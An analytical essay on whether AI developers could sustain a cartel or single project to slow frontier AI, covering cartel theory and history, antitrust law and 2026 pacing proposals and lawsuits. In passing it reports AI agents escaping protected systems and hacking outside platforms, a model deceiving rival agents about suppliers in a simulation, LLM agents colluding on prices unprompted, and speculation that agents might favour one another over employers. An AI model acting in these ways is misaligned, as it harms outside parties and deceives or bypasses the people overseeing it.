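*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the condition for a cartel to hold when the other members notice cheating after one period. The table also shows the lowest discount factor that keeps the cartel together when they take longer to notice.

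| Members | Cheating lasts 1 period | 4 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A member of a four-firm cartel will keep to the agreement only if it thinks a dollar at the end of the detection lag is worth at least 75 cents today. Ordinary interest rates rarely push the value below that. But the discount factor also includes the chance that the market will still exist. If four AI developers each see a 5% chance every month that some breakthrough will end the arrangement, a dollar six months away is worth at most 74 cents (0.95^6), so an agreement among them with a six-month detection lag would fail even at zero interest.

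### When one member can win everything

The repeated game relies on future profits to keep members honest. A race for a transformative technology may have a finish line, after which the losers have nothing to bargain with. Let the prize be *V*, which the members have agreed to share equally. A member that keeps its word gets *V*/*n*. If it secretly races ahead, it gets all of *V* unless the others find out in time, which happens with probability *q* and leaves it with nothing. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*V*, so the agreement holds only if

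*q* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

A cartel of two needs a 50% chance of detecting a cheater in time, a cartel of four needs 75%, and a cartel of ten needs 90%. Patience can't make up for poor monitoring, because the discount factor *δ* no longer appears in the condition. The timing of detection also matters more than it does in price-fixing. A price-fixer caught after two years still loses all its later profits, but a developer whose secret model has already won loses nothing by being caught.

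The requirement is looser if a secret attempt might fail even when nobody notices it. If an unnoticed attempt succeeds with probability *w*, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(*nw*), which is 50% for four members and a *w* of 0.5.

Stigler's arithmetic gives some idea of how hard these thresholds are to reach. An AI developer can secretly train a stronger model without offering anything to customers, but it needs staff. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of revealing the secret in time, the chance of detection reaches 75% when 138 people know and 90% when 230 do. Leading developers employ far more people than that, but they need not tell most of them what a training run is for.

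The condition also assumes that the other members can take away what a cheater gains. Price cartels punish cheating with price wars, but a price war would do little harm to a developer that had just built a superhuman researcher. The other members would need some control over its chips, power supply or staff, or a government willing to act for them.

Equal shares work only if the members have similar chances of winning alone. A leader that thinks its chance is 60% won't accept a quarter of the prize. Shares could match each member's chances, but the members may disagree about them. If three developers each put their own chance at 50%, no division satisfies all of them unless combining makes the prize bigger.

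Combining might do that by making the technology safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this with a model in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster worth zero to everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

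Suppose everybody knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore holds back only if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%, and at 0.2 or less it is zero.

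In the 80% case, racing is worth only 0.2 to the leader. An equal share in a single safe project would be worth 0.25 to each of four teams, so even the leader would gain by combining. This is probably the best argument that capable developers could agree on one project, but it holds only if they believe the danger is real. A leader that expects its AI to be safe at any speed would reject the offer.

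A cartel wants to know as much as possible about its members' conduct, but Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is partly because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Ideally, inspectors monitoring an AI agreement would report whether a member had broken the limits without revealing how close it was to winning. That is difficult because the same tests of a model would show both.

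All of this depends on the prize going to one winner, which Hanson doubted. In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman argued that an unstable arms race for a winner-take-all technology would need either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives. Hanson replied that brain emulation was no more winner-take-all than most technologies that displace competitors through lower costs, and that firms and nations would adopt it simply because it was profitable. If Hanson is right, the easier condition for repeated games applies, so rivals could sustain a cartel more easily, but they would also have less reason to suppress a lead.

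### From a cartel to one project

Even if developers keep to an agreement, several projects remain. The same would be true of the joint slowdown that the heads of leading AI companies called for in 2026. To end up with one project, the developers have to merge, pool their profits so that it no longer matters to them who wins, or promise to help whoever is ahead.

Stigler called merger the most comprehensive form of collusion. Once firms share owners and accounts, none of them gains by undercutting the others. But large organisations can be inefficient. Hanson similarly argued, in reply to Yudkowsky, that conglomerates usually suffer from rigid internal pricing and do better when split up, unless their businesses have a lot to gain from being together.

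Full mergers of cartel members are uncommon. The economists Marx and Zhou studied European cartels and found that, before July 1996, members formed about one merger or joint venture a year for every 40 cartels. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one merger or joint venture in a cartel lasting eight years, and most of these deals would presumably not include every member. The rate more than doubled after the European Commission began offering leniency to firms that confessed, then fell below its earlier level after 2008.

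Germany's dye makers are the best-known case of a cartel that became one company. In 1904 Bayer, BASF and Agfa agreed to pool their profits. Bayer and BASF would each get 43%, and Agfa 14%. Hoechst formed a second group with its partners. The two groups joined in a wider pool in 1916, when foreign competitors were using the war to build their own dye industries. Each firm still ran its own factories. In 1925 BASF absorbed five of the others and took the name IG Farben. The owners of BASF, Bayer and Hoechst each got 27.4% of the new company, and the owners of the three smaller firms shared the rest.

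The firms that formed IG Farben pooled their accounts for about twenty years before they accepted a single board, even though foreign rivals gave them a reason to unite. AI developers whose relative positions change every few months would have to agree on their shares much faster. But IG Farben didn't dominate the world market. In 1926 four British companies merged to form ICI, largely to compete with it. IG Farben went on to use slave labour at Auschwitz, and the Allies broke it up after the war.

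Profit pooling without a merger would lower the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If every member gets the same share of the profits whoever wins, enmity is zero and no member has a reason to skimp on safety. Owning a small stake in a rival lowers enmity much less. A company that owns a tenth of its rival and cares only about money still has an enmity of 0.9. Google, for instance, owns part of Anthropic, and the two compete hard.

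OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. As of late 2026, it is still competing with Anthropic and Google and has not announced that either meets the condition.

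OpenAI's promise to help a rival would require little of it until a rival came close to succeeding, when it would require a great deal. OpenAI could then avoid having to help by deciding that the rival was careless about safety. No rival can enforce the promise, and a one-sided promise gives the leader no assurance about what other developers will do. It would be more credible if several developers made it to each other and agreed in advance who would judge whether the conditions for helping had been met and what the helpers would receive.

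### How long cartels last and what ends them

Price-fixing cartels have often lasted for years. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow compare nine samples of cartels, with average durations of 3.7 to 10 years. The longest average comes from Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported. Many cartels collapse within a year, another large group lasts five to ten years, and a few survive for decades. Among 50 cartel episodes that historians and economists have studied in detail, the median duration was six years, but the mean was 14 because of a few very durable cases such as the De Beers diamond cartel.

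A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), follows 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. They averaged 7.4 members and operated mostly in concentrated industries, where the four largest firms held about three quarters of the market. The frontier AI industry probably has few enough leading developers to form a cartel, although the many smaller ones are a problem.

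Cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's theory suggests. In the 50 detailed episodes, new entrants ended just over a third of the cartels, arguments over shares and terms about a quarter, war 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Only three cartels ended because of cheating. In older statistical studies that put cheating and disagreement in one category, the two together caused between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, so the exact share depends on how researchers classify disputes.

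Authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 convicted cartels, as expected in a sample of convictions, sometimes after a member reported the cartel. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, an animal-feed additive. It did not report a cartel in methylglucamine, another chemical. Monsanto had refused to join the methionine cartel and had made it nearly worthless, whereas the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market. A member that goes to the authorities may therefore be giving up an agreement that has already failed.

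About a third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales fell below their allotted share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Makers of citric acid, for example, exchanged monthly sales figures in the early 1990s. If a company sold more than its quota one year, it had to buy from a company that had sold less than its quota the next year. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, and Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". This could be because cartels already in trouble have more cheating to punish, but the finding suggests that punishment is a poor substitute for good records and a fair division of sales.

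Studies agree less about how patience affects a cartel's survival. In the international sample, members close to bankruptcy could not wait for future profits and tended to cause their cartels to collapse, while changes in market interest rates made no difference. *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, finds that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

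Known cartels are not a random sample. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates are that authorities uncover only 10% to 33% of cartels. The rest may include the most successful, which stayed hidden, and the least successful, which collapsed before anybody looked. A stronger reason for caution is that members of a price cartel share a steady income, whereas one AI developer could take the whole prize. The record of price cartels therefore probably overstates how long developers would resist trying to take it. Still, an AI agreement would not need to last as long as these cartels did, because seven years would cover about 23 doublings of the time horizon at the present pace of progress.

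An agreement among AI developers would probably fail because of quarrels among members and competition from outsiders before anyone proved that a member had cheated. A member whose latest model was unusually good would ask for a larger share. Others might buy far more computing power than their agreed plans required, refuse inspections they used to accept, or stop reporting test results. If an outsider's models came within a few months of the members' own, each member would have less to lose by leaving.

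### The Phoebus light-bulb cartel

Most cartels restrict prices or quantities, but Phoebus, a cartel of light-bulb makers, also restricted how good the product could be. This makes it a useful comparison for an agreement to hold back a technology. Its members, which signed the founding convention in 1924, included Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands, Tungsram of Hungary, Tokyo Electric and the leading French and British makers. The American company General Electric did much to set up the cartel but took part only through its British subsidiary and affiliates in Brazil, China and Mexico. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) recounts this history using the historian Markus Krajewski's research.

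The members divided the world into zones and gave each manufacturer a quota. *Monograph of the electrical industry* explains that they based each member's share on its turnover in a single year and guaranteed it the same share of any later growth. They also exchanged inventions. They considered a common sales organisation, which would have made them more like one company, but rejected it because they thought they could reach their aims without it. General Electric bought significant stakes in the other members over the following decade, but the firms kept running their own factories.

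A household bulb in 1924 could burn for 2,500 hours or more. The cartel set a standard of 1,000 hours so customers would have to buy replacements sooner. Making a bulb that reliably failed on schedule took years of research on the shape and material of the filament. Hundreds of factories had to send samples regularly to a central laboratory in Switzerland, and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long or not long enough. Members also paid fines for exceeding their sales quotas, which the cartel kept adjusting, according to EC&M, a trade magazine for electricians.

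Some members cheated by selling bulbs designed for a higher voltage than the customer's supply, which made the bulbs dimmer but longer-lasting. The cartel's development department noticed the pattern in its voltage statistics, and Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to General Electric's international arm that the members must not "sink back into the same mire" of long-lived lamps. This monitoring seems to have worked, as the average life of a standard bulb from the members' factories fell by a third between 1926 and 1933–34, from 1,800 hours to 1,205.

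Whether this harmed customers is disputed. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner, so manufacturers have to compromise between efficiency and lifespan. According to Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, Britain's Monopolies Commission examined the charge in 1951 and dismissed it as misconceived. Manufacturers had told the commission that 1,000 hours was the best compromise. But Krajewski found that the cartel's researchers did not look for bulbs that were both brighter and longer-lived, as competing firms might have done. In either case, rivals on several continents held one another to a technical limit for years.

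The Phoebus light bulb cartel had less success with outsiders. Tokyo Electric was a member, but many small Japanese workshops outside the cartel exported cheap bulbs in growing numbers. By Krajewski's figures, Japan's output rose from about 45 million bulbs in 1922 to about 300 million in 1933. In 1931 a Swedish consumers' co-operative opened its own factory, Luma, to undercut the cartel's prices. General Electric's main patents were expiring at about the same time. The Depression weakened Phoebus further, and the Second World War ended it about fifteen years after it began, well before the 1955 end date in its agreement.

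In some places, lamp makers kept co-operating after the Phoebus cartel ended. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 November 1951 vol 493 cc20-3W* (1951) records that about 60% of Britain's lamps still came from members of an association that restricted competition. In the United States, Forman (1949) held in *United States v. General Electric Co* that General Electric had broken antitrust law, partly through its dealings with Phoebus.

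An AI cartel could copy the light bulb cartel's Swiss laboratory by testing its members' models against an agreed limit on capability. The bulb cartel could always obtain samples because bulb makers had to sell their bulbs to profit from them, but an AI developer can use its strongest model for internal research without showing it to anyone. Inspectors would have to look inside the company, and a member that was good at hiding models could keep the most important one from them.

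### Copies of one mind

Cartels need quotas, laboratories and fines because their members have different interests. In response to the emulation post, Shulman imagined a project that scanned a few clever people with relevant skills and a common ideology, then ran millions of copies. The copies would start with exactly the same aims, so their interests might not diverge. They could buy up computing hardware in several countries and strike deals with governments, acting as a cartel with what Shulman called "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

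Hanson was not convinced that copies would stay united, asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" A project run mainly for profit would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, and such people are unlikely to be pathologically loyal. It would also take time to learn how to alter human nature enough to make them that loyal.

Shulman answered that nobody would need to alter it. The project could test copies exhaustively for loyalty before relying on them, and regularly replace working copies with fresh ones from a saved state before their experiences made them diverge. The copies could settle their differences by voting and enforce the results on each other. They would also know that if they didn't stay together, they would face unrestrained competition. Shulman also doubted that profit would decide who got scanned, since any American or Chinese president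 who understood the stakes would nationalise the firm.

Shulman's argument explains how large one project can grow better than it explains how rivals would combine. Loyal copies would remove much of the friction that Stigler and Hanson expected in very large organisations. But copies that all work for one developer are still one project, and a competitor with its own brain scans could run an equally united workforce against them. Copies could unite rivals only if several of them depended on the same mind. That seems more likely with AI models than with brain scans, because thousands of companies already run agents based on a handful of models. If those agents favoured one another over their employers, they could form a cartel without any human agreeing to it.

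Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other with no means of communicating. Two programs learned to earn about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 64% for three programs and 56% for four. Collusion therefore gets harder as numbers grow, as the repeated-game condition predicts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts on their own, although this took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

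Language models reach prices above the competitive level much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4 set prices, and the agents settled on such prices within a few hundred rounds without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Agents that are copies of the same model do not necessarily co-operate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of identical models play a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. Over successive generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and grew richer together, but agents based on GPT-4o did not, even though they were also copies of a single model. This fits Hanson's remark about twins, but it also supports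 Shulman's view that a project could choose minds that work well together.

These were all games with many rounds, in which agents could see each other's moves and had future gains to protect. None offered a single prize worth betraying the others for. In February 2026, the company Andon Labs described a simulation that came a little closer. Several AI agents ran competing vending machines, and the aim was to finish with the most money. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, but when they asked where to buy stock, it sent them to expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones secret.

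## Getting the law to permit or enforce the agreement

Phoebus could fine members whose light bulbs lasted too long partly because cartels were legal in most of its members' home countries. General Electric, which had to obey American antitrust law, never signed the agreement itself.

Where cartels are illegal, courts treat the agreement as void, so members can't sue a defector. Members also have to meet in secret and keep few records, which makes it harder to check on each other. Many authorities offer leniency to the first member that confesses, so every member has to worry about being reported as well as undercut. Where cartels are legal, members can sign a contract, appoint auditors and sue for damages. A government that supports the cartel can also make outsiders join.

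A contract alone would be weak protection in a race for one enormous prize, because a court can't collect more in damages than the violator owns. The members would need a court or agency that could stop a secret training run in time.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Breaking it can be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Customers and competitors who suffer a loss can also sue for three times their damages.

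Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements under one of two tests:

- **The per se rule** covers agreements that nearly always harm competition, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Good motives and reasonable prices are no defence.
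- **The rule of reason** covers most other agreements. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

An agreement to improve products more slowly doesn't clearly fall under either test. It fixes no price, but it limits what customers get for their money. The closest precedents come from the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting anything, so no court decided the question. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel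 exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel even though it didn't fix prices. But both cases concerned companies that held back a safer technology, and AI developers would say they were holding back a more dangerous one.

Safety is a poor defence in American antitrust cases because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that an agreement promotes competition. They can't argue that competition itself is bad for the public, because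 only Congress can make an exception on that ground.

AI developers could still cooperate in many ways under this ruling, such as by publishing common safety tests, which would help customers compare models. But the claim that they would build safer models if they raced less is close to the argument the engineers made and lost.

### What happened when governments backed cartels

German law enforced cartel contracts for half a century. In 1897 Germany's highest court let an association of Saxon wood-pulp makers enforce its contract against a member that had sold outside the joint sales office. The judges thought that preventing ruinous price-cutting could serve the public as well as the producers. By the 1920s Germany had about 2,000 cartels or more. A 1923 decree let the government act against abuses and allowed members to leave for good cause, but cartel contracts remained enforceable. In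 1933 the Nazi government gave its economics minister the power to create compulsory cartels and force outsiders to join.

Legal enforcement solved several of the problems that trouble secret cartels, though not always in the way the members wanted. Before the First World War, Germany had nearly all the world's known potash, a mineral used in fertiliser. When the potash producers' cartel was close to collapse, parliament passed a law in 1910 that stopped members from undercutting each other by giving each mine a quota and taxing sales above it. But new mines could claim quotas too, so investors sank many more shafts than the market needed. Germany lost its monopoly after the war, when France took over the mines in Alsace.

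The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan is a closer comparison, because two governments were managing a fast-moving technology. American chipmakers had accused Japanese firms of selling memory chips below cost. Under the agreement, the American government used each Japanese firm's costs to calculate a minimum price for that firm. Japan's trade ministry monitored export prices and pressed firms to produce less. In 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, which no private cartel could have done.

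Memory-chip prices normally fell steeply every year, but in 1987 and 1988 they stopped falling, and some chips sold for about twice their earlier price. Both the agreement and strong demand contributed. Japanese firms made large profits. American computer makers paid more for chips, and most of the American firms that had left the memory business did not come back. Government backing had made the existing producers hold back, but it did not stop an outsider from catching up. South Korea's Samsung, which had not been part of the agreement and had been losing money on memory, could now sell at the higher price, and by 1993 it was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

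### The 2026 request for a waiver

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter that went further. It called on the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

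Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
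2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the one that looks like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would be "legally challenging". He asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

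Two days later, Altman disagreed about the law, saying that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

The first reaction from a competition authority was hostile. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". The administration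 later dismissed the request as moat-digging, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption that companies had raised with Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had called his narrow.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American enforcer wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. The EU chief's view that competition mitigates risk also matters, because an American waiver would not protect the companies from European law.

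### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and the other executives' replies were an acceptance, so the four companies made an agreement under section 1 to improve competing products more slowly. Subscribers would then get less for their money.

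The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Stan, it treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. This does little to weaken the plaintiffs' case, since under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous would not excuse the companies.

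The case has at least three weak points. One is that there may not have been an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. Executives who publicly endorse each other's ideas have gone beyond parallel behaviour, but nobody announced how much slower the companies would go, when they would start or what would happen to a company that didn't slow down. Lehane's statement is better evidence, because it describes competitors working together. But that work could have been on safety tests, and Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI.

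Harm will also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs, who sued six days after the essay appeared, would have to show that subscribers received worse models than they would have without the alleged agreement. The companies could point out that METR still found AI time horizons doubling every 3.6 months in November. Progress might have been even faster without the alleged agreement, but the plaintiffs would have to rely on that hypothetical comparison.

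The law also protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt other firms. Much of what the executives said in September was an appeal for government action. The plaintiffs have tried to avoid this defence by saying that they object only to a private deal made without an exemption, not to requests for an exemption or for regulation.

When Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* on 3 October, the lawsuit was still at the complaint stage, so the plaintiffs had alleged an agreement but no court had found one. No class had been certified, and subscribers had nothing to claim. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because if it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question executives under oath.

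One group of plaintiffs accuses the companies of agreeing to be too cautious, but another accuses them of losing control of their models. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected systems in July and hacked an outside platform, and that developers were later investigating thousands of similar incidents.

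### Whether developers need an exemption

The argument for an antitrust exemption is that no company can slow down alone without losing business to the others, and that the law may punish them for slowing down together. Fear of triple damages could stop even lawful talks. If the danger is as close as Amodei thinks, the companies can't wait years for the courts to explain what they may discuss.

Opponents can accept that the danger is real. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. A company in that position gains if its competitors stay behind it. Karpf takes this as a reason for governments, rather than the industry, to set the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,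 go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Both sides could be right about motives, since the same agreement could reduce a real danger and protect the companies that signed it. Its terms are a better guide to its likely effects than its members' sincerity. An exemption that let companies share accident reports and test results would do little to protect incumbents, but one that let them set the pace of progress or decide who qualified as a safe developer would give them much of what an ordinary cartel wants.

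In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether a joint slowdown would need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The panel was not a random sample and its answers are anonymous, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many lawyers hold each view.

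Companies can already reduce their legal risk in several ways. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The main options under American law differ a good deal in what they protect.

| Route | What it offers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
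| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC gives its view of a proposed plan | The FTC can withdraw it, and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Registered research venture | Courts apply the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses | Covers joint research, but generally not a promise to do less research elsewhere |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies get a defence against antitrust claims for actions within the agreement | The government has to sponsor it, find a threat to national defence and supervise the talks |
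| Joint lobbying | Companies can ask together for a law that slows everyone down | Protects the request, but not a private slowdown in the meantime |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Can cover whatever Congress chooses | Needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto |

The first three options would probably be enough for shared tests and joint safety research. A promise to slow down would need one of the last three, all of which depend on the government. The Defense Production Act is the most interesting because the president could use it without a new law. But the current administration would have to sponsor the agreement, and it has accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition.

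By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed law had five elements: required risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators working inside each company, limits on how quickly AI can take over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. One of those limits would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Companies that obey such a law don't need an antitrust waiver, because they haven't made an agreement with each other. The law would also bind American developers that never joined the September talks.

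That makes it a stronger tool than a cartel, but it doesn't obviously favour the leader. A limit on very capable models affects the leader first, and followers can use the delay to catch up. But a rich company can pay for costly audits more easily than a new one can. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a better chance of legislation once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

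If the agencies refuse to issue letters and Congress passes nothing, the companies will probably limit themselves to safety tests and public statements. A company leaving joint talks on its lawyers' advice would be an early sign of failure. A law that provided for licences, inspectors and the power to halt a training run would be a sign that somebody could hold developers back.

### A slowdown lets outsiders catch up

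Even a legal slowdown restrains only the developers it covers. Suppose the members are six months ahead of an outsider and agree to work at half speed. Over the next twelve months, they make six months' worth of progress while the outsider makes twelve, so the outsider catches up.

More generally, let *L* be the lead in months at the old pace, *s* the members' new speed as a fraction of the old one, and *f* the outsider's speed. After *t* months the lead is *L* − (*f* − *s*)*t*, so it disappears when

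*t* = *L* / (*f* − *s*).

The table gives this time in months for an outsider that keeps going at full speed (*f* = 1).

| Lead at the start | Members at 90% speed | Members at 75% speed | Members at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 months | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 months | 120 | 48 | 24 |

A gentler slowdown preserves the lead for longer but gains less time for safety work each month. The two effects cancel out exactly, so whatever speed the members choose, they will have delayed their own progress by *L* months when an outsider at full speed catches up. Developers with a six-month lead can therefore delay the frontier by at most six months before an outsider overtakes them. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but unless outsiders slow down too, the members would have to fall behind to get it.

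If each mandatory 90-day wait delays the members by the full 90 days, two waits use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter if people and older models kept making progress during the waits.

But outsiders may not keep up full speed, although the members can't count on that. A follower that learns from the leader's products has less to copy when the leader slows down, and it may find the last few months of the gap harder to close than the first. If it moved at 75% of full speed while the members moved at half speed, it would need 24 months to close a six-month gap, instead of the twelve it would need at full speed. Some followers might also choose to slow down once they caught up, if they were worried about the same dangers as the members.

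Amodei's plan tries to deal with outsiders by combining the slowdown with international talks and continued limits on chip exports to China, and he argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Preserving that lead would depend almost entirely on the export limits and the talks. If the members work at half speed, they keep a six-month lead only if outsiders slow by half too. An antitrust waiver can't slow outsiders, and an American law can slow only the developers within its reach.

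## Shutting out entrants with patents, networks and acquisitions

A slowdown among the leading developers gives others time to catch up, and the high prices of an ordinary cartel attract new entrants, which often end it. A project that wants to dominate therefore has to keep out firms that can't yet compete, including ones that don't exist yet. Companies have tried to do this with patents, pooled licences, refusals to connect with rivals' networks, exclusive contracts and takeovers.

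### Patents and pooled licences

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, now usually for 20 years from the application date. It keeps an entrant out only if the entrant can't design around it and a court will uphold it. In a patent pool, several owners combine their patents and license them together, which makes designing around them harder because an entrant needs permission from all the owners at once.

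In December 1908 the major American film producers and the leading distributor formed such a pool, the Motion Picture Patents Company. It controlled patents held by Thomas Edison and others on cameras, projectors and film. Cinemas had to pay $2 a week to use a patented projector and could show only licensed films. Eastman Kodak, the biggest supplier of raw film, agreed to sell only to licensed producers. The pool's distribution arm, the General Film Company, pressed other distributors to sell their businesses to it or lose their licences, and by 1912 William Fox's firm was almost the only licensed distributor that had not sold.

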